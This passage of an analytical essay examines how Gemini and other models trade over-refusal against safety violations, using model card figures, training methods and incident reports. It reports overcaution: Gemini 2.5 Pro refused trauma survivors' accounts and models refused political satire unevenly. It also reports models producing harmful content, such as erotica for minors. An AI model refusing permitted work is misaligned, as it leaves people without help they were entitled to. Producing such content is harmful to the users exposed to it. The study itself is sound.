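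Google disclosed the regressions and got bad headlines that a less open company would have avoided. This doesn't excuse its late model cards, but critics should be careful about treating a published regression as worse than an unpublished one, because companies that see a competitor get bad press for being open have a good reason to publish less.

The published scores didn't show how serious the violations were. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch that Google had given few details about the cases in which 2.5 Flash broke the rules. Without those details, independent analysts couldn't tell whether there was a problem. This criticism is fair and applies equally to the June card.

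Even a modest sample would help, if Google let outsiders read flagged answers picked at random. If they read 300 and found no serious violations, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the flagged answers were serious. If they read 20 and found none, they could only rule out a share above roughly 14%. The sample would have to be random, because 300 examples selected by Google would prove very little.

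If Google is concerned that later models could learn from published prompts and spoil the test, it could show the sample to a few outside reviewers in confidence. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a more elaborate arrangement for a Gemini Flash-Lite model. Outside organisations, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI benchmark developer MLCommons, test the model on confidential prompts inside a system that uses cryptography to keep the prompts out of future training.

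This method lets outsiders measure a model without revealing their test, so they no longer have to rely on the developer's scores. That is a different problem from Woodside's, and a score from a confidential test still wouldn't show the public what a violation looks like. The method also came too late for the Flash comparison, because Google had already shut down 2.0 Flash on its developer service.

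### Gemini for children

When the first reports appeared, Google was also planning to open Gemini to children under 13, and the OECD's entry on the regression mentions the coming launch in its title. Parents might accept a more permissive model for novelists and programmers but still worry about a ten-year-old using it.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the versions of Gemini for under-13s and for teenagers. *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), published on 5 September, rated both "High Risk" overall. The reviewers concluded that both appeared to be the adult Gemini with some extra safety features, and that a product for children should be designed for them from the start. Common Sense Media's longer assessment of the teen version, *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025), criticised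 its lack of mental health support and its protections, which worked inconsistently when teenagers most needed them.

The rating covers the whole product, including the filters, age settings and instructions that Google adds to the model. Google had put 2.5 Flash into the Gemini app by then, so 2.5 Flash may well have written some of the answers that worried the reviewers. But a single rating can't show that the product had become less safe. A children's version built on 2.0 Flash might have received the same rating, since the main criticism was that Google had adapted an adult product.

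That criticism makes the regression more relevant to children. If the children's version is the adult model behind a filter, the filter has to catch whatever the model gets wrong. If the filter blocks 90% of violating answers, and the model's violation rate on some set of risky prompts rises from 10% to 18.7%, the share that reaches the child rises from 1% to 1.87%, an 87% increase. A filter that was especially good at catching sexual and hateful text could prevent this, because Google found the increase in those areas.

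Google's own child safety results cover content that sexualises or exploits children and don't measure whether an answer is suitable for a child to read. Google's reviewers judged the sexually suggestive passages in historical fiction "not egregious". That may be sensible if the user is an adult novelist, but a parent could reasonably disagree if the reader is eleven.

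## Can a model refuse less without breaking its rules more often?

It can, at least on Google's tests. Gemini 3 Flash, the successor to 2.5 Flash, wrongly refused fewer borderline prompts than 2.5 Flash and broke the content rules less often on text and images. Other Gemini models also became more helpful, but with very different losses in safety, so Google probably could have avoided some of 2.5 Flash's 8.7-point regression in text safety.

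### Flash-Lite and Pro

Google wanted the whole 2.5 family to refuse less. Google DeepMind compared two versions of 2.5 Pro with the much older 1.5 Pro in May 2025, and 2.5 Flash-Lite with 2.0 Flash-Lite in July 2025. The changes are in percentage points.

| Test | Flash-Lite, thinking off | Flash-Lite, thinking on | Pro, March version | Pro, May version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text violations | +1.2 | +3.7 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
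| Violations in other languages | +1.7 | +1.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 |
| Image violations | −0.4 | −5.6 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Tone | +6.2 | +9.9 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Instruction Following | +29.7 | +32.0 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

With thinking off, Flash-Lite gained about 25 points of Instruction Following for each point it regressed on text safety. With thinking on, it gained about nine, and the final 2.5 Flash gained fewer than four. These ratios should be roughly the same if helpfulness and safety trade off at a fixed rate.

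The ratios are uncertain, though, because the text regressions are small. If the margin of error is 2.6 points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, Flash-Lite's real regression with thinking off could be from zero to nearly 4 points. At 4 points, its ratio would be about the same as that of the April preview of 2.5 Flash.

Flash-Lite may also have benefited from starting out stricter. In the technical report, 2.0 Flash-Lite was even stricter on English text than 2.0 Flash, and in the threshold model described earlier, loosening a strict model adds the fewest violations at first. The two models could have started at different points on the same trade-off curve. The image results are harder to explain this way. With thinking on, image violations fell by 5.6 points while Instruction Following rose by 32 points, and moving a single refusal threshold can't reduce both violations and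 unnecessary refusals.

2.5 Pro improved on every test, but much of that improvement comes from the choice of baseline. 2.5 Flash also improved when compared with 1.5 Flash, with 8.2 points fewer violations on English text and a 13.6-point gain in helpfulness. The figures for the May version of 2.5 Pro are similar, at 8.6 and 10.9. A comparison with 2.0 Pro might have revealed a regression like Flash's, but Google released 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, according to Google DeepMind's index of model cards.

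The change between the two Pro versions is better evidence because both are compared with the same baseline in the same table. From March to May, Pro's Instruction Following score rose by 6.6 points, while its text violations fell by 1.6 points and its image violations by 2.0. Over nearly the same period, Flash gained only 3.4 points on Instruction Following, and its text violations rose by 4.6.

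The improvement doesn't seem to come from a smarter model. The May version of Pro was better at writing code but slightly worse on most of the other benchmarks in Google DeepMind's model card, including mathematics and image understanding. The card still listed over-refusal as one of the model's main safety limitations.

Google's June technical report contains less favorable results for 2.5 Pro. Compared with 1.5 Pro, its English text violations were only about one point lower, its image violations were nearly two points higher, and its helpfulness was about 15 points higher. The final version may have lost most of the text improvement as it became more helpful, much as Flash had a month earlier. But Google had also updated its text tests, which could explain the whole difference.

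### Gemini 3 Flash and its successors

Google's model cards for later Flash models compare each model with the one before it. Lower is better in the last column of the table below, whereas higher was better in the old Instruction Following row.

| Model | Compared with | Text violations | Other languages | Images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
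| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

The results for 3 Flash are hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off. Refusals fell sharply, and there is no sign that violations rose, although chance could account for some of the improvement in safety. Google DeepMind built 3 Flash from Gemini 3 Pro, a larger and more capable model, so 3 Flash may simply have been better at telling harmless requests from violating ones. Google hasn't explained what it changed in the training.

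Since then, unjustified refusals have risen with every release. Each rise is small and could be chance, but if the real rate weren't changing, four rises in a row would happen only about one time in sixteen. In 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, violations on text and in other languages fell as refusals rose slightly. This is the reverse of 2.5 Flash's trade-off, on a much smaller scale. Google has called the refusals "low" in each of these cards without giving the rate.

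The rate rose by 0.25 points for 3.6 Flash even though Google DeepMind had trained that model to refuse fewer beneficial requests. The training may still have worked if it was aimed at subjects such as chemistry and network security, where Google was also adding safeguards, and the refusal test contains few prompts about them.

3.7 Flash got slightly worse on both text violations and unjustified refusals. If the changes are real, the model became a little worse at telling requests it should refuse from those it should answer, because simply refusing more or less readily would have improved one measure and worsened the other. The model still became more capable in general. Google DeepMind reported a rise from 52 to 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and from 78.0% to 85.8% on a test of command-line work. So developers can't count on greater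 general capability alone to solve the problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a similar case. Its average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is roughly human-expert level, but no safety score in Google's card changed by more than a third of a point from 3 Pro. Google wrote that 3.1 Pro "outperforms" 3 Pro on safety, but two of the three violation rates had risen by a tenth of a point, so "no change" would have been more accurate.

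The worst result in the later Flash model cards is a 5.4-point rise in violations outside English for 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind wrote that safety in these languages had "regressed slightly", but the rise is larger than the 4.1-point text regression that made headlines in 2025. If the tests are at all comparable, it also cancels nearly all of the improvement Google reported for 3.6 Flash two releases earlier.

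This regression is also harder to excuse than the one in 2.5 Flash. In 2025, Google could point to a big improvement in helpfulness, whereas 3.8 Flash refused slightly more borderline prompts than 3.7 Flash did. English violations fell by 0.4 points at the same time, so progress in English evidently doesn't carry over to other languages automatically. Google doesn't name the languages or explain the cause.

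Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's index lists a model card for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on 13 October 2026. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). None of the three is a Flash model, so comparing them with 3.8 Flash would not separate the effects of model type from those of training.

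### Why the changes can't be added up

From 2.0 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the changes in the text column are +8.7, −3.1 and −3.9. If these changes can be added together, text violations are 1.7 points higher in 3.5 Flash than in 2.0 Flash. Including 3.8 Flash brings the total to +1.1, so Google's newest Flash model may still be slightly less safe than 2.0 Flash, which Google replaced in 2025.

The total change from 2.0 to 3.5 Flash depends heavily on the source used for the first step, from 2.0 to 2.5 Flash. The technical report implies a rise of 4.5 points for that step, not 8.7. If the rise was 4.5 points, 3.5 Flash is 2.5 points safer than 2.0 Flash.

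Both sums have the same flaw, which is that each card uses a different test. Suppose A, B and C are three models in a row, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are violation rates on an old test and a new one. The two cards give

[*v*₁(B) − *v*₁(A)] + [*v*₂(C) − *v*₂(B)]

but the comparison people want is

*v*₁(C) − *v*₁(A) = [*v*₁(B) − *v*₁(A)] + [*v*₁(C) − *v*₁(B)]

These are equal only if the change from B to C is the same size on both tests. A test with fewer borderline prompts will usually show a smaller change, even for the same models.

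If the tests behind the two Gemini 3 cards produced changes half as large as the 2025 test would have, the 7-point improvement from 2.5 to 3.5 Flash would be worth 14 points on the 2025 test, and 3.5 Flash would be 5.3 points safer than 2.0 Flash. If the newer tests instead produced changes twice as large, 3.5 Flash would be 5.2 points less safe than 2.0 Flash. Both possibilities are consistent with Google's published figures.

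The image column is good evidence that the tests changed a lot. By the earlier calculation, 2.5 Flash must have broken the rules on at least 12.9% of the image prompts in its own card. 3 Flash improved by 2.3 points, so its rate on the same test would still have been at least 10.6%. Yet Google then reported no change on images for four releases in a row.

If two equally safe models had a violation rate of about 10% on a test of 1,000 prompts, their measured rates would match to within 0.05 percentage points only about 3% of the time. Four matches in a row would be almost impossible. More likely, the newer models hardly ever fail the current image test, perhaps because Google replaced the prompts or made the autorater more lenient. A test that every model passes can't show an improvement, and it might miss a small regression too.

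Google also changed its description of the tone test, from a measure of the model's refusals through 3.7 Flash to a measure of the model's responses for 3.8 Flash. In the 3 Flash card, Google DeepMind didn't specify whether the baseline was the final 2.5 Flash from June or the preview from September 2025.

Google could fix this by keeping one old test unchanged and running every new model on it. It could use that test only to track long-term change and keep improving its main tests, which would address the usual objection that developers overfit to a test they use for years.

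xAI already does something like this. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reused the refusal test from its earlier Grok 4 card. The test consists of requests that break xAI's policy, in several languages, and a separate model judges whether Grok helped or refused. The drawback is that it covers only one kind of mistake. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Rewards based on written rules

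Several training methods are supposed to reduce both kinds of mistake at once. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one from OpenAI. It was intended to replace human judgements about safety, which are slow to collect and go out of date whenever the company changes its policy.

They first decided what kind of response each type of request should get: an ordinary answer, a brief refusal, or a gentler refusal for someone in distress. They then wrote simple statements that can be true or false of a response, such as that it contains an apology, that it is judgemental, or that it provides forbidden content. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a weighted sum of these estimates is added to the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

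*R* = *R*<sub>helpful</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *φ*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *φ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the estimate for statement *i* and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. The team set the weights using a small set of artificial responses, ranked from ideal to unacceptable according to the rules. As with Google's Critic, a policy change doesn't require people to judge thousands of new answers. Staff can instead rewrite the statements and refit the weights.

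Mu and colleagues trained one model for helpfulness alone, one with added human feedback on safety, and one with the rules. Human reviewers then checked the models' responses.

| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human safety feedback | 0% | 15.3% |
| Written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

OpenAI's main figure was an F1 score, an average that is low when a model does badly on either measure. Training with rules scored 97.1, and training with human feedback scored 91.7. This is a practical achievement, because few people would want an assistant that refuses 15% of harmless requests.

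But compared with each alternative, the rules reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. They led to 12 points fewer wrongful refusals than human feedback, but also to some unsafe answers, where human feedback had led to none. Compared with helpfulness training alone, they more than halved the unsafe answers but slightly increased wrongful refusals.

In the threshold model, the gap between harmless and violating requests is about 3.6 standard deviations for helpfulness training alone and 3.8 for the rules. These are close enough that the rules may mainly have improved where the model sets its refusal threshold, without making it much better at telling the requests apart. If 2.0 Flash's threshold was badly placed, moving it would still have helped many users while adding few violations, which is roughly how Google describes its own aim.

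In 2026, Xue et al. and Kim and Kim each tried changing the training data for open models. Both changes sharply reduced over-refusal, but in each case compliance with harmful requests rose on at least one test.

### Reasoning about the policy

A model that thinks before it answers could use that time to work out whether a request breaks a rule. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained models to do this. They gave a reasoning model each prompt along with the relevant part of the safety policy, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also had the policy, filtered out poor examples.

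They then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so it had to learn the rules well enough to recall them unprompted. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge that could see the policy scored the model's answers. Guan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model was harder to trick into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than the company's earlier GPT-4o. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

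xAI used a similar approach for Grok 4.20. The company first trained the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on both benign and harmful requests. It also had the model generate attacks for use in training. Including benign requests matters, because a model that only ever sees harmful ones can earn full marks by refusing.

This may be why Grok 4.20 completed far more of SpeechMap's requests with reasoning on than with it off. If Grok learned its policy mainly as a chain of reasoning, it would plausibly fall back on cruder refusals when it can't reason. However, the SpeechMap score doesn't measure how many of the extra answers broke xAI's rules.

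Thinking helped Gemini less consistently. In 2.5 Flash-Lite, it reduced image violations but increased text violations. Time to think probably helps only if the model has learned to use some of it to check whether its answer would break the rules.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI changed its approach again with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice between answering and refusing is part of the problem, because it forces the model to guess what the user intends. The model often can't know this, as with the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting.

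Safe-completion training judges the response instead. The model learns to give as much help as the policy allows, which may mean a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, or a refusal that suggests something safer. In reinforcement learning, each response gets a score for helpfulness, *h*, and a score for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

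The scores below are invented, but they show how this would work for the shopkeeper's question.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for defeating security tags | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Common tricks to watch for, and where to put staff and cameras | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The third response wins easily, and it helps a shopkeeper without helping a thief much. A model trained only to comply or refuse is less likely to learn to respond this way.

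Multiplying the scores also removes a problem with the simplified reward discussed earlier, in which doubling the points for helpfulness led the model to take bigger risks. With multiplication, doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward, so the ranking of the responses stays the same. A response with a safety score near zero also gains almost nothing from being more helpful.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. They also ran a controlled experiment in which the safety training was the main difference between the models. Google hasn't published a comparison of that kind for 2.5 Flash. Safe-completion training made the models more helpful and safer, particularly on requests with both good and bad uses, and the remaining failures were less severe. This is the best evidence so far that a change in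 training can improve both helpfulness and safety, although it comes from the company that sells GPT-5.

At least one outside test of GPT-5 was less encouraging. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. With so few prompts, the gap of 9 percentage points could be due to chance, and the group's definition of a harmful answer may be stricter than OpenAI's. The two models also differ in much more than their safety training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that works on a developer's own tests will work everywhere.

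Unlike a refusal, a partial answer can give the user harmful information if the model misjudges how much detail is safe. A patient user could piece together more by asking several innocent-looking questions. Partial answers are also harder to evaluate, because an automated judge has to rate how harmful they are, and such judges are already unreliable at determining whether a response is harmful at all.

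It isn't clear how much safe-completions would have helped with 2.5 Flash. They work best when a safe answer is still useful, as with the requests about shoplifting or chemistry. The model's extra violations were mostly sexual or hateful passages in creative writing. The novelist with the fascist mayor might accept a toned-down speech, but someone who wants an explicit scene will probably see a milder one as a polite refusal.

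## Is permissiveness a sound aim for training?

Training a model to refuse less makes sense when it refuses too much, as Gemini 2.0 Flash apparently did. Permissiveness is a weaker goal in itself, because a model can also become more permissive by answering requests it should refuse. How far a developer should go depends on whether needless refusals or unsafe answers do more harm, and developers' tests can miss some of the worst cases of both.

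### What refusals cost

In May 2025, days after the first news reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke more safety rules, Google faced the opposite complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was building tools that let survivors of sexual violence record their experiences and turn them into structured reports for legal use. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, the preview of 2.5 Pro refused to process these accounts, even though Darcy had used Google's settings to allow them. Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the tools, and that some got stuck in the middle of interviews with clients. Users of InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, began getting messages that their experiences were too explicit to process.

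These refusals seem to have protected no one. Someone who describes an assault to report it already knows the details. Under Google's "Help the user" aim, the model should also answer whenever a permissible answer exists.

The evidence comes almost entirely from the developers. Google confirmed that it knew about the complaint but didn't explain the change. A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, offers to share examples of the refusals but doesn't include any. One reply pointed out that preview models are for testing, not for finished products, which is a fair criticism of anyone who builds a service for vulnerable people on one. But another reply complained that Google had silently redirected requests for the March preview to the May one, so a developer could have received the new model without changing anything.

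By Google's figures, the May version of 2.5 Pro refused less than the March version, and its Instruction Following score was 6.6 points higher. That score is an average over many borderline prompts, so it can rise even when one group of users loses a service that used to work. Google may also have changed a separate filter at the same time. Either way, someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that over-refusal was decreasing.

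A second complaint more clearly suggests a filter. In *Breaking changes migrating from 2.0-flash-lite to 2.5-flash-lite*, a developer who had used 2.0 Flash-Lite to sort and moderate user-uploaded images reports that the 2.5 Flash models rejected any image with a hint of pornography, giving only "OTHER" as the reason. The developer sent images in batches of 30, and one such image blocked the whole batch. If one image in a hundred triggered the block, about 26% of batches would fail.

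The developer was looking for pornography to remove, so the block disabled a safety tool. Yet in Google's tests, 2.5 Flash-Lite handled far more borderline prompts acceptably than 2.0 Flash-Lite did. Training a model to refuse less does little for users whose requests the filter blocks.

Someone sceptical of permissiveness could rightly reply that these cases call for better judgement, and that a model can in principle help survivors and moderators without becoming readier to write racial abuse. But the experiments on open models showed that training a model to answer harmless requests can also make it answer harmful ones. A developer who refuses to accept any increase in violations will probably have to leave some survivors without help.

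### Refusals and political speech

Refusals can also favour some viewpoints over others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public rules for its models, tells them not to avoid topics in ways that might "shut out some viewpoints from public life" if repeated at scale. A writer can try another newspaper if one turns down an essay, but has fewer alternatives if a handful of models help write much of what people publish and they all refuse to help with that essay.

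In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that if it trained models to decide which instructions deserve obedience, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for a company to be modest about its own moral views, but it can't avoid moral judgements altogether, because any list of forbidden content contains some.

The best evidence of uneven refusals comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Its staff asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. In five of them, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, the authorities enforce laws against criticising those in power. The models refused 34% of the requests about these five places and 14% of those about the other five, which included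 Japan and the United States. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so those laws didn't apply to the person asking.

Gemini 3 Pro refused about 2 of a possible 200 requests (1%) about the freer places and about 60 of a possible 200 (30%) about the more repressive ones. It wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against Charles III, but none of the five against the king of Cambodia. When it refused requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, it usually mentioned laws against insulting royalty. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable, and the Board couldn't tell whether the pattern came from the training data, deliberate restrictions or something else.

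Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests. This supports the case for permissiveness, since a model that never refuses can't refuse selectively. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was almost as even-handed while refusing about a quarter of the requests on both sides. Its users got less help with political writing, but the refusals didn't favour one kind of government.

Gemini 3 Flash was also among the models least likely to give their own opinion of a government. So permissiveness can vary with the request. A model can write whatever political flyer the user wants and still decline to say whom it would vote for, which seems reasonable for a product that people of all political views use.

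When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that they refused less than 2% of the time on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who called refusals "an important part of building a model" and didn't see why a company would advertise having fewer. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ+ rights organisation, objected to Llama 4's references to discredited "conversion therapy", arguing that presenting junk science alongside established research legitimises falsehoods.

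GLAAD's complaint concerns accuracy more than refusals. A model can discuss conversion therapy at length while making clear that medical organisations condemn it. But when a model refuses less, its mistakes on such subjects reach more people, so a developer that cuts refusals has to put more work into getting the answers right.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a bias. In the Oversight Board's test, Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests for critical material about the freer places, but 30% of those about the repressive ones. Meta and the Board used different prompts, so their figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Meta's 2% is a poor guide to how often the model would refuse a Thai dissident's requests.

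### One model for everyone

The main practical argument against making Google's models more permissive is that the same underlying models serve adults, children and developers. The right response often depends on who is asking. A love scene that suits an adult novelist doesn't suit a 13-year-old, but both can request it in the same words.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a ‘bug’ that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (2025) describes how ChatGPT wrote graphic erotica for accounts registered as under 18, and sometimes encouraged those users to ask for something more explicit. OpenAI confirmed the fault, said that its policies prohibited such responses to minors, and began to deploy a fix. Google has had similar trouble. Gemini acted out a rape scene during a test of its protections for teenagers, according to a journalist's account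 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Common Sense Media has also rated Gemini "High Risk" for children and teenagers.

Defenders of permissiveness can reply that these were failures to protect minors, and that limiting every adult to what suits a child would be a strange way to fix them. This is persuasive as far as adults' rights go, but it doesn't remove the practical risk. If a model will write erotica for adults, protecting minors depends heavily on the age check, whereas a broken check would do little damage if the model refused everyone.

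A team can also misjudge the trade-off when helpfulness is easier to measure than harm. Suppose that a model gives a seriously harmful answer in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. A test of 1,000 such conversations would easily reveal a 30-point gain in helpfulness, but would have only about a 1% chance of including a seriously harmful answer. A team relying on that test would probably see the gain and miss the harm, even though ten million conversations would produce about a hundred such answers.

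Some harms also develop slowly. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT had talked to him about methods of suicide more than 200 times. These allegations don't establish that a more permissive policy was the cause, but single-prompt tests would be a poor way to find a problem that builds up over hundreds of exchanges.

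Besides testing ordinary conversations, developers write prompts meant to provoke bad answers. This makes rare failures easier to find, if someone has thought of them. The harm from refusing is also hard to measure. When a survivor gives up on an app, no answer is flagged, and the May version of 2.5 Pro got a better score just as Darcy's users were getting stuck.

However, the two kinds of hidden harm aren't equally bad in every subject. An unnecessary refusal to write a satirical poem is an annoyance, while a wrong answer to a suicidal teenager could be fatal. So it makes sense to be permissive about satire and fiction and much stricter about suicide methods. Google's results for 2.5 Flash fit this approach to some extent, since the dangerous-content rate in its red teaming barely moved. But the text and image scores in its model card combine all subjects, so readers can't check whether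 the results really fit.

### What happened at OpenAI

Google was following a trend when it trained 2.5 Flash to refuse less. OpenAI had announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that no idea was "inherently off limits" for discussion as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. It still forbade the model to give bomb instructions or violate privacy.

Under the October 2025 edition of the spec, the model should refuse only when its rules or instructions require it. Only sexual content involving minors is prohibited in all circumstances. The spec allows sensitive content such as erotica and gore in suitable contexts, for example medical or historical ones. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He defended the decision after it drew criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the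 'moral police of the world'*).

OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI shelved it partly because advisers feared users would form unhealthy emotional attachments and investors thought it offered little profit for the risk. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* adds that the US Federal Trade Commission was examining how chatbots affect children, and that xAI had drawn condemnation after people used its Grok chatbot to make fake sexual images of real people, including children.

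OpenAI's engineers also found it difficult to train models to produce sexual content reliably after building them to avoid it. When they trained on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about illegal acts, including incest and bestiality, and the engineers struggled to filter these out. Google's extra violations were milder, but the difficulty is similar. A developer wants to permit one kind of content and also gets some related content it did not want.

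As of September 2026, ChatGPT's adult mode had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Some users had already noticed the gap between OpenAI's announcements and ChatGPT's behavior, as in *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a complaint on the company's forum.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI also launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. Elgan (2026) argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the launch was an admission that the company knew how to make its chatbot less harmful and chose not to do so for adults. That conclusion is hasty, because some of the same limits would hinder a crime novelist or a nurse. But a separate version doesn't guarantee safety. Bonifacic (2026) reported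 in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that in October Common Sense Media judged the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and another is minimising harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

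The revision retreats from permissiveness less than the emphasis on values might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. For example, the model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it.

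### Model, policy or test

When violations rise along with helpfulness, a developer can retrain the model, rewrite the policy or correct the test. The right choice depends on the answers the test flagged, so someone has to read them.

Suppose a novelist asks Gemini for a speech by a fascist mayor, Gemini writes it, and the autorater flags it as hate speech. The reviewer at Google has to decide whether the company is willing to let its model write such a speech, and then check whether the written policy allows it.

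| | The policy allows it | The policy forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| The speech is acceptable | Correct the test | Rewrite the policy |
| The speech is unacceptable | Tighten the policy, then retrain the model | Retrain the model |

In one version of the speech, the mayor promises to "clean up" the market square, the crowd cheers, and a shopkeeper at the back quietly takes down the sign with her family's name on it. The menace is plain, and the speech would be useless as propaganda. If the policy allows fictional villains to use dehumanising language, the autorater made a mistake, and Google should correct it, perhaps with examples of fiction. If the policy bans all dehumanising language, regardless of speaker or purpose, the autorater may have applied it correctly. Google should then change the policy, because it doesn't want to prevent this speech.

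In another version, Gemini writes two pages of fluent abuse against a real minority, with invented crime figures and a call to drive them out of town. Anyone could delete the mayor's name and post it. Most people would find this unacceptable from a general-purpose assistant, and Google's rule against dehumanising text covers it. Here the model is at fault and needs training on better ways to serve the novelist.

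Many speeches would fall between these two. A serious novel about fascism may need a persuasive speech, since readers otherwise won't understand why the town followed the mayor. Two careful reviewers could disagree about such a speech, and retraining or a better autorater won't resolve that disagreement until Google decides what it wants.

The choice of repair matters because each one has side effects. The final 2.5 Flash produced 87 extra flagged answers per thousand prompts. Suppose 45 of them are acceptable and within the policy, 30 are acceptable but against the policy, and 12 are unacceptable. If Google retrains the model until all 87 disappear, it loses 75 acceptable answers. If it treats all 87 as test errors, the 12 unacceptable ones remain.

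Correcting the test is the tempting option because it takes little work and lowers the violation rate without changing any answers. To guard against this, Google could have reviewers judge answers from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote them, then run both models on the corrected test.

In its documents, Google mostly blames the test for the regressions. After a manual review, it judged many of the flags to be false positives, and it says it keeps refining the autorater. Gemini 3 Flash had fewer text violations and fewer unjustified refusals than 2.5 Flash, which is some sign that Google worked on the model too. Before that, though, the regression was larger in the final 2.5 Flash than in the April preview.

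There is little sign that Google rewrote the policy. It called the remaining violations "not egregious", which amounts to a fourth response, in which the developer keeps the rule, accepts that the model breaks it, and releases the model. If Google is content for Gemini to write mildly hateful passages in historical fiction, its rules should allow them; otherwise, even mild violations are failures of the model.

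Google could defend this arrangement by comparing it to a speed limit. Police may ignore drivers who go slightly over 30 miles an hour, but if the limit were 35, many drivers would go slightly over that. A strict rule might likewise keep the model's mistakes mild. This is a reasonable way to run a training programme, but it makes the violation rate a poor guide to harm, and readers of the model card can't tell where the enforced limit is.

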